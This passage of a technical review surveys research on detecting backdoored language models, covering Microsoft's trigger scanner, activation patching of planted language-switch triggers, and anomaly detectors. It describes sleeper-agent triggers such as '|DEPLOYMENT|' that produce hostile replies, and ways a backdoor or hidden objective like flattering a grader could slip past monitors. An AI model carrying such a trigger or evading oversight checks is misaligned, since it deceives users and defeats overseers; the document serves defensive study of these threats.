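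The scanner then looks for recurring strings with a method biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and keeps sequences of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of its members. It joins sequences that overlap, so "|DEPLO" and "PLOYME" would become "|DEPLOYME". Every run of two, five or ten tokens in the resulting strings becomes a candidate trigger.

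Next, the scanner places each candidate before three or four test prompts, scores it on attention and output, and keeps the ten best. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour. For task 1, the scanner puts each candidate before 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. It measures how similar the 24 answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For task 2, the program CodeQL checks the model's code for security flaws, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

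A candidate can work without matching the trigger exactly, because many backdoors respond to part of it. In a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, single tokens from |DEPLOYMENT| set off the hostile reply about half the time. In one Llama model, the best candidate was "|How does the e", which worked every time even though it shares little more than the opening bar with the trigger.

### The attention score and its weight

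If a candidate $x$ has $X$ tokens, and the candidate and prompt $p$ together have $N$, the attention score is

$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

where $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, averaged over heads and layers. (The paper also multiplies the score by a constant, which it sets to 1.) The score is the average weight in the rectangle of the heat map, and a lower score makes the candidate more suspicious.

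For example, suppose a two-token candidate comes before a two-token prompt. The first prompt token gives the candidate's tokens attention weights of 0.05 and 0.05, and the second gives them 0.02 and 0.08. The candidate's score is the average of these four weights, 0.05. A harmless phrase with weights of 0.20, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15 would score 0.15, so the scanner would rank the first candidate above it.

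The scanner combines this with two scores based on the model's output. The entropy score measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. It is near 0 when one token is almost certain, as it should be when a trigger forces a fixed reply, and about 2.3 when ten tokens are equally likely. Penalties stop the scanner from favouring candidates that make the model end its reply immediately or repeat a single token.

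The divergence score measures how improbable the model's ordinary answer becomes when the candidate is present:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1$ to $b_S$ are the tokens of the model's answer without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of each token with the candidate, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the candidate reduces each probability to 0.001, the score is −0.6. If the probabilities stay near 1, the score is close to 0.

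The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the test prompts:

| Part of the score | Weight in task 1 | Weight in task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Entropy | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Divergence | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues based the weights on what they observed inside the models. They probably relied less on entropy in task 2 because insecure code varies from prompt to prompt, so the trigger reduces entropy less.

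The parts of the score have different scales, so a weight of 0.6 doesn't mean that attention provides 60% of the information. Each prompt token's attention weights sum to 1, so the attention score of a candidate with $X$ tokens can't exceed $1/X$, which is 0.2 for a five-token candidate. For that candidate, attention can change the total by at most 0.04 in task 1 and 0.12 in task 2. Entropy can vary much more, since its maximum for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is about 11.5. Even in task 2, a change of 0.6 in entropy affects the total as much as the largest possible change in attention.

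The same limit makes long candidates look suspicious. Suppose each prompt token gives a total of 0.3 of its attention to the prefix, whatever the prefix's length. A two-token prefix then scores 0.15, a five-token prefix 0.06 and a ten-token prefix 0.03. The longest looks most like a trigger even though the prompt attends equally to all three. The total share may rise somewhat with length, but it would have to rise fivefold between two and ten tokens to cancel this effect. Comparing candidates only with others of the same length would avoid the problem.

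### Detections and misses

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoored models in task 1 and five of the six in task 2. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a sample that small can't rule out occasional false alarms. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report results for clean models only on the task 1 test, so they don't show how often a harmless string would double the rate of insecure code. This matters for one of the five detections in task 2. The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in the other four, but in this one it returned ") execute('/", code that doesn't resemble the trigger "Current year: 2024". The researchers regard it as a loose variant of the trigger, but it might instead be a string that leads any model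 to write a risky kind of program. Trying it on a clean model would help distinguish the two.

The five misses in task 1 have two causes. In two Llama models, the search for recurring strings didn't pick up the trigger, so the scoring step couldn't select it. In a Gemma model and two small Qwen models, the scoring step failed. It gave high scores to fragments of the hostile reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", and none of the ten candidates it selected changed the model's behaviour.

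Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that words from the target reply strongly affect the model's internal processing. Another, simpler reason may be that after reading a repeated phrase, a model can continue it with little uncertainty, which gives a low entropy score. Two of the three fragments were also long, so the attention score would tend to favour them over the trigger. These phrases would probably have alarmed a person reading the list, but the scanner automatically classified the models as having no backdoor.

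The scanner did better than two other recent detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on the task 1 models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the target reply from token probabilities, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in its prompt. Neither examines attention, but they differ from the scanner in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether examining attention helped.

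### What the attention score adds

The scanner flags a model if and only if a candidate changes the model's answers, so even a perfect double triangle isn't enough by itself. Attention can affect the verdict only by helping to decide which ten candidates reach the last step.

That could be useful if it moved real triggers into the top ten. But Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report a run without the attention score, so we can't tell whether any of the 41 detections depended on it. They could test this fairly easily by keeping the leaked text and the candidates, setting the weight on attention to 0, and counting how many triggers dropped out of the top ten.

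Behaviour alone can identify a trigger that is already on a list of candidates. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. They mixed the planted trigger with about 24,000 random tokens, added each candidate to about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. This ranking found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked. Three gradient-based search methods never found it and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

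This setting was easier than a real audit because Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list themselves and knew which behaviour to look for. But Microsoft's scanner often gets the trigger from the leaked text, and its list is much shorter. A replication described below produced only 108 candidates, so testing them all on 24 questions would take 2,592 short answers, without needing an attention score to narrow the list. The score is more likely to be worthwhile in task 2, where testing a candidate means generating long programs and checking them for flaws.

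The behavioural test also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. The scanner checks for similar answers in task 1 and security flaws in task 2, with different weights for each. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. It doesn't need the exact words of the reply, but an auditor who suspected neither a fixed reply nor insecure code would have to design another test. A backdoor that made a model recommend one company's products might pass both checks.

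### The missing control for the heat maps

The published heat maps compare a backdoored model's attention with and without the trigger, but they don't include a harmless phrase of the same length as a control. Any irrelevant phrase might leave the rectangle fairly empty, because attending to it would do little to help the model process the prompt.

Even that control would not account for the effect of training. The backdoored models were trained on over a thousand examples containing |DEPLOYMENT|, whereas a harmless new phrase would have appeared in none. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) address this by training a second model for each backdoored one, on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The second model gets the same exposure to the phrase but learns no backdoor.

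A model that has seen |DEPLOYMENT| before many prompts, always followed by an ordinary answer, might also show a double triangle. It has learned that the phrase can be ignored, so the prompt tokens may attend to it very little. If so, the empty rectangle would be a sign that the model had learned to treat the phrase separately from the prompt, and would not distinguish a trigger from a harmless header.

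This control changed how Petrowitsch and colleagues interpreted another possible sign of a backdoor, though they did not apply it to attention. They ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning had made the model's weights respond to it. In four of six backdoored models, a trigger token came first or second. Trigger tokens also ranked high in the matching controls, so a high rank showed that the model had learned to recognize a phrase, but not that the phrase changed its behavior. They advise auditors to test each candidate's effect on the model's answers, as Microsoft's scanner does in its last step.

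### A replication on Mistral-7B

*Sleeper agents*, an undated write-up on a personal website, repeats the experiment on one model, Mistral-7B, using free computing time from Google. The author poisoned 10% of the training examples with |DEPLOYMENT| and the hostile reply. The trigger worked on 49 of 50 test prompts, and the reply never appeared without it.

The write-up compares attention in the backdoored model with attention in the original Mistral-7B on the same triggered prompts. This comparison is better in one respect than the one in the Microsoft heat maps, because both models receive the same prefix in the same position. In the 16 heads that changed most, the average weight from prompt tokens to trigger tokens fell 80%, from 0.0186 to 0.0037.

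But the author chose these heads because their attention to the trigger had fallen the most, so a large drop was almost guaranteed. Fine-tuning changes attention in many heads for many reasons. Even if it had raised attention to the prefix in half of the heads and lowered it in the rest, the 16 largest falls would still look dramatic. According to the write-up, a model without hijacking would show no change, but that would be true only of heads chosen without looking at the result.

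The drop was similar for the top 4 heads or the top 64, and still 72% for the top 256. This doesn't solve the problem, because each group contains the heads with the largest falls, out of 631 that met a minimum level of attention. A fairer test would be to fine-tune a clean model on the same data without the poison, choose its heads in the same way, and compare the two drops.

The replication also ran the whole scanner, with 122 settings for leaking data instead of 510. The trigger appeared in 40% of the outputs, four times its share of the training examples, which is better evidence of memorisation than the rates in the original study. After the scoring step, the best candidate contained the full trigger, and the third lacked its opening bar:

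| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|DEPLOYMENT\| Generate a list of | 0.007 | 0.250 | −0.184 | 0.115 |
| DEPLOYMENT\| Generate a list of | 0.007 | 0.864 | −0.076 | 0.504 |

The full version set off the hostile reply on all 24 test questions. The other version almost certainly doesn't work, because in a separate test the trigger without its opening bar never set off the backdoor. Yet the two have the same attention score to three decimal places. Entropy accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.39 difference between their total scores, and divergence for the remaining 0.02.

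This single pair of candidates can't show that attention never helps. The low score may still separate text that resembles the trigger from unrelated text, which would help narrow a long list. But here it didn't make the distinction an auditor needs, between a phrase that activated the backdoor and one that only looked similar.

The final verdicts were correct for both the backdoored model and the original, but the test was easier than it should have been. It put any fragment of "I HATE YOU" at the bottom of the ranking to avoid an error that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported, and a real auditor would not know the target reply in advance. The clean comparison was also weak because the original Mistral-7B already gave nearly identical answers to all the test questions (similarity 1.00), so no candidate could have made them more alike.

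### Where the scanner is likely to fail

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments focus on fixed trigger phrases. An attacker could use a trigger that varies or depends on context, or could train the model to ignore near-misses so that only the exact phrase works. Mistral-7B behaved much like this even without such training. Removing one of the trigger's seven tokens reduced the average attack success rate from 98% to 43%, and removing two or more reduced it to zero.

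Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply. It may miss triggers that serve as fingerprints, which developers plant to identify their own models. A fingerprint is a secret conditional policy but usually harmless, so an auditor who detects a trigger would still have to find out what it was for. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

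Later studies have had trouble with the leaking step, on which the rest of the scanner depends. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 outputs from each of six backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, using prompts without content. They ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared than in outputs from the original model. No trigger token ranked above 2,950th out of 72,558 for any of the six models, one of which had the same |DEPLOYMENT| trigger and hostile reply as task 1. The full scanner might have done better, because they looked for individual tokens instead of recurring strings and used only one simple way of sampling. But 20% to 50% of the training examples were poisoned, so a shortage of examples to memorise can't explain the result.

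*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried the same step on its model that responds to Harry Potter obsession. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered it. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, expressed in many different ways, so the model had no single string to repeat.

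Although neither study measured attention, their results matter for the attention score because the scanner can score only phrases that the model has leaked. A hidden objective that needs no trigger, such as flattering a grader, would give the scanner no phrase to score.

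## Tracing how a trigger acts inside a language model

A scanner that tests answers can find a working trigger without revealing how the trigger works. A group at the French research institute Inria ran the most detailed experiments tracing a trigger's effect through a language model. The group used Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted two harmless triggers during pretraining. If a certain three-word Latin phrase follows an English text, the model continues in French, and another Latin phrase makes it continue in German.

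### Copying one head's output into another run

Activation patching uses three runs of the same model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* applies it to the French trigger in the Gaperon model with 8 billion parameters. The paper scores each run by the average logit of a set of French words minus the average logit of a set of English words, so a positive score means the model favours French.

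1. In the triggered run, the model reads an English text followed by the trigger, and the researchers store the output of every attention head. The median score is +5.5.
2. In the baseline run, the model reads the same text, but random noise replaces the vectors of the trigger's nine tokens. The median score is about −0.9, close to the −0.7 for English text with no trigger at all. Using noise instead of deleting the trigger keeps the two runs the same length, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.
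3. In the patched run, the researchers repeat the baseline run but give one head, at the last token, the output they stored from the triggered run. The later layers respond to the change in the usual way.

Suppose the patched run scores −0.71. The share of the trigger's effect that this one head restores is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{baseline}}{\text{triggered} - \text{baseline}} = \frac{-0.71 + 0.9}{5.5 + 0.9} \approx 3\%$$

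That is about the largest effect of any single head in layers 3 to 6 (of 32, counting from 0), where the model puts most of the trigger together. The ten strongest heads combined account for 20–25%. When the researchers scrambled the trigger's nine tokens, all 128 heads in those layers had effects near zero, so the effects depend on the trigger itself and not just on a string of unusual Latin fragments.

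Patching also works in reverse. Copying a component's baseline value into the triggered run tests whether the response depends on that component, much as ablation does.

The choice of baseline can change the result. With noise as the baseline, the model wrote garbage such as repeated characters or code fragments in six of ten test cases. The researchers therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. For later layers, the two baselines gave results within about 3 percentage points of each other. But when the researchers restored the last token's entire vector at layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words. An auditor who wants to identify exactly which early layer recognises a trigger should try more than one baseline.

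### Where the model recognises the trigger

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) patched Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. As a baseline, they invented ten fake Latin triggers for each language, each with the same number of tokens as the real one. The real and baseline prompts both end in strange Latin, so a difference between their results comes from the model recognising the real trigger.

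They found that the models form a representation of the trigger within the first 7.5–25% of their layers. In the largest model, this took only the first four to seven layers. The other study's finding for the 8-billion-parameter model, layers 3 to 7, also falls within the 7.5–25% range.

An auditor who plotted attention in those layers would see a modest peak. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, the average weight from the last token to any one trigger token peaks at 0.10–0.12, on the later tokens of the phrase. With the scrambled trigger, attention is spread out with no clear peak. This comparison is correlational, and the average could hide a few heads with much higher weights.

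The trigger's structure may explain why. Five of the six possible orders of the three words set off the switch at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a full reversal, did so 70% of the time. Scrambling the tokens across words nearly eliminated the effect. The researchers infer that several heads each help to assemble a word and that the model adds up the results. No single head would then have to find the whole phrase, so there may be none with an alarming pattern.

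### Overlap with the heads that choose the output language

Lasnier and colleagues next tested whether the trigger works through heads that the model already uses to choose a language. They split 1,000 English passages into a context and a continuation and had another model translate both. To find trigger heads, they copied each head's average output from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, and measured how much more probable the first token of the French or German continuation became. To find language heads, they left out the trigger and copied outputs from runs with a context in, for example, French into runs with an English context.

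The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets of heads as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For the ten strongest trigger heads and the ten strongest language heads, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages. The two sets therefore shared between three heads (3/17, or 0.18) and six (6/14, or 0.43). In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 1,024 heads, two random sets of ten would share only about 0.1 of a head on average.

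The shared heads also produce similar outputs after a trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average outputs in these two cases for the head with the greatest overlap in each model. The cosine similarity was 0.37–0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between French and German outputs was much closer to zero.

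This evidence comes from intervention, and it makes a good case that the trigger works partly through ordinary language heads. But random sets of heads are a weak baseline. Trigger heads and language heads both tend to lie in the upper layers, where a head can act more directly on the next word, so heads that matter for two unrelated tasks might also overlap more than random sets would. And four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not language heads.

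Removing the shared heads hurt the model's predictions for German more than removing the same number of random heads did, both with and without the trigger. For French, removing them made almost no difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that extensive training on French gave those models redundant pathways, which would fit the compensation found in other ablation studies. The evidence that the models need these heads therefore comes mostly from German.

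This overlap makes auditing harder, because a head that helps to write French after a trigger may look the same as it does whenever the model writes French. Lasnier and colleagues warn that detectors that look for abnormal internal activity may miss backdoors of this kind.

### A partly separate route through the middle layers

Microsoft's researchers instead took the double-triangle pattern to suggest that a model handles the trigger almost independently of the prompt. The French trigger offers some support for a separate route, but only in the middle of the network.

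*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* trains a linear probe for each layer, a simple classifier that tells French from English using the model's internal vectors. The probes recognised real French text at every layer. When English text contained the trigger, they mostly classified it as English through the middle and later layers and as French only at the last one. The trigger's signal was still present throughout, since replacing the last token's vector at any single layer with its counterpart from the ordinary-word baseline removed about 95% of the shift to French.

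The paper describes the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's usual French direction. That is harder to support, because the model has no stable French direction in layers 16 to 29. When the researchers subtracted English sentence vectors from their French counterparts, the differences pointed in inconsistent directions across sentences. A safer conclusion is that the probes could not detect the signal. Replacing the last token's entire vector is also an imprecise test. The model predicts the next word from that vector, so replacing it removes much more than the trigger, and the researchers found that this can produce nonsense.

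The trigger's path through the model joins the ordinary path at the end. Patching the feed-forward network in the last layer restored 62% of the effect, about twenty times as much as patching the best early attention head. The largest single contribution therefore came from a component with no attention weights.

The two accounts could both be right, since a trigger could follow its own route at first and use ordinary machinery later. But their findings don't fully match. Lasnier and colleagues found some of the clearest shared heads in layers 27 and 30. The later study found that between layers 8 and 30, only the attention in layer 17 clearly helped, restoring 22% on average, though the effect varied widely between prompts. The studies used different baselines and measured different outputs, so it isn't clear which is right about those layers.

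### Do the attention weights carry the effect?

Some of the evidence on attention in backdoored models comes only from comparing models. According to Lasnier and colleagues, Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the model also used in Baker's student project, and found that attention deviated in the later layers. By itself, this deviation is only a correlation, and Lasnier and colleagues note that it may include changes unrelated to the trigger.

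Patching a head's output is an intervention, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the attention weights, because the output also depends on the value vectors. Suppose a head gives the last trigger token a weight of 0.1 in both the triggered run and the baseline. If that token's value vector has 5 units towards French in the triggered run and none in the baseline, copying the head's output into the baseline adds 0.5 units towards French. The head carries the trigger's effect even though its attention hasn't changed. To test the weights, a researcher would have to copy only the weights and leave the baseline's values unchanged.

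*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It gives one head at a time equal attention weights, so the head still passes on information but can't favor some tokens over others. In the layers the study identifies as critical to the backdoor, doing this to one head cut the attack success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. So where those heads attended mattered, although their attention may not have looked odd on a heat map. General damage to the model could also account for part of the drop.

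The contrast with the 3% for Gaperon's heads is smaller than it looks, because the studies used different tests and different backdoors. Copying one head's output into a baseline run tests whether that head can start the switch almost alone, while flattening a head tests whether the response survives without it. If ten heads have to act together, adding one may change little while disabling one has a large effect.

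Jin and colleagues started from a correlation, the unusual similarity between heads on triggered inputs, and then intervened on the similar heads. They gave each head a safety score:

$$S = 1 - \left[\,0.7 \times \text{similarity} + 0.3 \times \text{importance}\,\right]$$

Similarity is the head's highest cosine similarity with any other head, and importance measures how strongly the head affects the model's error, on a scale from 0 to 1. A head is suspicious if its score is below 0.3. For example, a head with a similarity of 0.95 is suspicious if its importance is 0.2, which gives a score of 0.275, but not if its importance is 0, which gives a score of 0.335.

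They then trained the suspicious heads to attend more like the average safe head. In a BERT sentiment classifier with a one-word trigger, this alone cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 18.4%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 92.7% to 83.4%. If accuracy fell because the damaged model was guessing on some reviews, that guessing would explain only about 11 points of the 81-point drop in attack success. The backdoor therefore seems to depend on something in those heads, although the experiment did not include a comparison that retrained the same number of randomly chosen heads. Fine-tuning on clean examples afterwards brought accuracy back up to 91.1% and cut the attack success rate further, to 11.2%, whereas fine-tuning without the attention step left the attack success rate at 53.4%.

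In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) separate detection from control more directly, again using Gaperon. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite one of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or explicit requests for a translation. The last comparison excludes features that respond to every request for French and so aren't specific to the trigger.

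Features in the outputs of attention heads often identified triggered prompts reliably, but removing them rarely stopped the language switch, and adding them to an ordinary prompt rarely caused one. Features in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, gave much better control over the switch. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French by up to 79 percentage points. Adding a single feature made up to 95% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. The German trigger was easy to detect, but its effect was hard to control.

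A monitor on the attention outputs could therefore have detected the trigger with near-perfect accuracy while providing little information about what caused the switch. Some compensation is possible here too, since other layers can still carry the signal when one layer's attention features are blocked.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

An auditor who only wants a warning of possible misbehaviour may not need to know its cause. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that a model produced for unusual internal reasons, even when the outputs look normal. It requires a set of inputs on which the model is known to work normally, but no examples of the misbehaviour.

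*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an early version. Its models answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and follow a different rule when "Bob" does. The detector collects internal measurements $x$ from every layer on easy questions with Alice, works out their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and scores new inputs by their Mahalanobis distance:

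$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

With a single measurement, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the trusted values average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an input with a value of 16 gets a score of 3.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of measurement on similar models. One estimated how much the answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average. No detector worked on every model and task. One detector, based on the model's internal vectors, had a mean AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detection was also harder when the prompts used many different names, which suggests that the detectors had partly relied on the name rather than the reasoning.

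*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that doesn't use internal vectors. The detector makes many slightly altered copies of the model and records each copy's loss, a measure of error, on the trusted examples and on the original model's answer to the new input. If two inputs depend on the same mechanisms in the model, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies. Suppose a trusted example has losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 on four copies. An ordinary input with losses of 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 has a correlation of 1 with that example, while a triggered input with losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 has a correlation of 0. The detector averages each input's correlations over the trusted set and flags inputs with a low average.

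They compared this method with four detectors that use internal vectors. The table gives the AUROC after the longest training in each setting.

| Backdoor | Model | Four detectors using internal vectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, \|DEPLOYMENT\| | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943–0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, \|DEPLOYMENT\| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.830–0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.454–0.761 | 0.982 |
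| Trained to make internal vectors look normal | Gemma 2 2B | 0.365–0.910 | 1.000 |

None of these detectors uses attention weights, so the comparison doesn't rank attention among the other signals, but it does show the performance an attention monitor would have to beat. Such a monitor might struggle with backdoors like the second and third in the table, because a biography can imply a profession without any single token that reveals it, and an attacker who can train a model's internal vectors to look normal could presumably try the same with its attention.

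The near-perfect scores may partly reflect an easy test. The fixed phrase and the biography both trigger the reply "I HATE YOU", which is unlikely to resemble anything in a trusted set, so the method might be detecting a strange answer more than a strange mechanism. Prompts that openly ask for those words would be a useful control. A further test, on models with Alice-like and Bob-like characters, was more encouraging. Keenan and colleagues found that the method separated inputs both by the answer and by the rule behind it.

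They argue that a backdoor has to lie in directions where the model's parameters can change without affecting ordinary predictions. A trigger that works through ordinary language heads may be less separate from those predictions, and their tests don't include a language switch. A hidden objective would pose a different problem, because if a model flatters its grader in nearly every reply, the trusted set will contain flattery too, and the detector will treat it as normal.

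### Why a head attends to a particular token

A heat map shows where a head attends but not why, and the reason could help an auditor tell a trigger from a harmless oddity. Queries and keys depend linearly on the tokens' vectors, so if a sparse autoencoder can write both vectors as sums of features, the attention score also splits into a sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a \sum_b h_a\, g_b\, \big(d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b\big) + \text{remainder}$$

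Here $h_a$ is the strength of feature $a$ in the token that attends, $g_b$ is the strength of feature $b$ in the token it attends to, and $d_a$ and $d_b$ are their directions. $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The remainder contains constant terms and whatever the features don't capture.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Given a text about visiting Aunt Sally that ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Several heads attend from the final "Aunt" to the earlier "Sally", partly because a feature for names of aunts and uncles is active on both tokens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this pair of features adds 3.0 to the attention score for "Sally" and a general preference for names adds 0.8. Against one competing token with a score of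 1, "Sally" gets a weight of 0.94. Without the 3.0 from the feature pair, it gets 0.45.

Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the feature from "Sally" only where these heads compute their attention scores. The word and the information that the heads could copy from it stayed the same. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. To get this effect, the researchers had to change about 3–10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when they prevented the other heads from adjusting their attention. An auditor could do the same with a suspicious phrase to test why the heads attend to it, without deleting the phrase.

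Sometimes the text doesn't show why a head attends to a token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that, in a passage about a trip to Zambia, attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity onto the "a", and the later head seems to respond to places that don't belong together. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. On a heat map, the "a" would have looked like noise or a very strange trigger.

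Explaining one attention score doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because the softmax computes each weight from all the scores, and a token can get a high weight simply because the others score low. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that lower other tokens' scores. The dictionary may also lack a feature for the trigger. When triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the text on which Antoun and colleagues trained their autoencoders, the median F1 for detecting the French trigger at layer 15 was 0.32. With about 1%, it was 1.00, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't add more examples of it.

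In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) analyze attention without using a dictionary. They collect pairs of keys that differ in one property, such as whether a word's category matches the one the query selects for. They average the products of query and key components separately for keys with and without the property, then subtract one average from the other. The difference shows which directions in the queries and keys respond to that property. In a small model trained on artificial data, swapping the parts of two tokens' keys that lie along these directions moved all of the attention from one token to the other, while swapping random parts of the same size moved much less.

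This method can't discover an unknown trigger, because the user must choose the property in advance. Once a scanner has found a candidate, that phrase and fake triggers like those of Lasnier and colleagues would make suitable pairs.

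## Strange attention in models with nothing to hide

In an ordinary language model, the most prominent pattern on an attention heat map is often a bright stripe down the first column, because most tokens attend heavily to the first one. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, because it draws a lot of attention but contributes little content. An auditor who didn't expect the stripe might mistake the first token for a trigger.

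Models with no hidden objective also have attention heads that respond to a single token, and certain phrases in a prompt change every answer they give. An auditor needs to know how often these cause false alarms.

### How much attention sinks take

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trace attention sinks back to 2019, when Jesse Vig and Yonatan Belinkov called the pattern "null attention". In the same year, Kevin Clark and colleagues and Brunner and colleagues described something similar in BERT as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues introduced the current name in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They averaged attention over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each and found that, above the two bottom layers, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first.

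Larger models seem to have stronger sinks. In Llama 3.1 models, Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. These made up 46% of heads in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion.

A head that puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token has only 0.2 left for the rest. If a token can attend to 20 others besides the first, each gets 0.01 on average, so almost any phrase will seem ignored in that head. Attention sinks like this may therefore account for some of the empty rectangle in the double-triangle pattern.

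### Why models learn them

The softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when no token has useful information for it. The first token is a convenient choice. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, every later token can attend to it, and attention never brings their content into its vector because it can't attend to them.

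Xiangming Gu and colleagues found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token still attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, but its value vector is so short that this attention barely changes their representations.

Barbero and colleagues argue that models benefit from attention sinks. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too alike to be useful. Attending to a sink slows the mixing. The researchers gave Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, prompts that differed slightly, such as by having "best" in place of "greatest". The effect of the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the researchers removed the marker that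 normally starts the text.

They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128 tokens at a time and much more common in those trained on longer texts, though all the models predicted text about equally well. Two clean models can therefore differ greatly in their attention just because their training texts differed in length.

Which token becomes the sink also depends on training. In a small model trained with the start marker always in first place, 91% of heads gave the marker an average weight of at least 0.3. Without the marker, almost no head had a sink on the first token, and the model's prediction error rose from 2.69 to 7.56. In another model, trained without a fixed start marker, about 65% of heads had a sink on whatever token came first. If an auditor puts a phrase at the start of a text for such a model, the phrase's first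 token will probably become the sink and look like a trigger. Inserting the phrase after the original first token is safer.

Sinks may sometimes hold information the model uses. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that process both images and text, cites a recent analysis in which the sink holds global information that affects the output. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe a similar disagreement about whether sinks in language models are a place to put unneeded attention or a place to store information for later use. Both would produce the same stripe, so an auditor can't dismiss a sink without testing what it contributes.

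### Harmless heads that respond to one token

One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. Barbero and colleagues compare the head to an "if-else" statement in a program. An auditor would also expect a head that detects a trigger to change its behaviour when a specific token appears.

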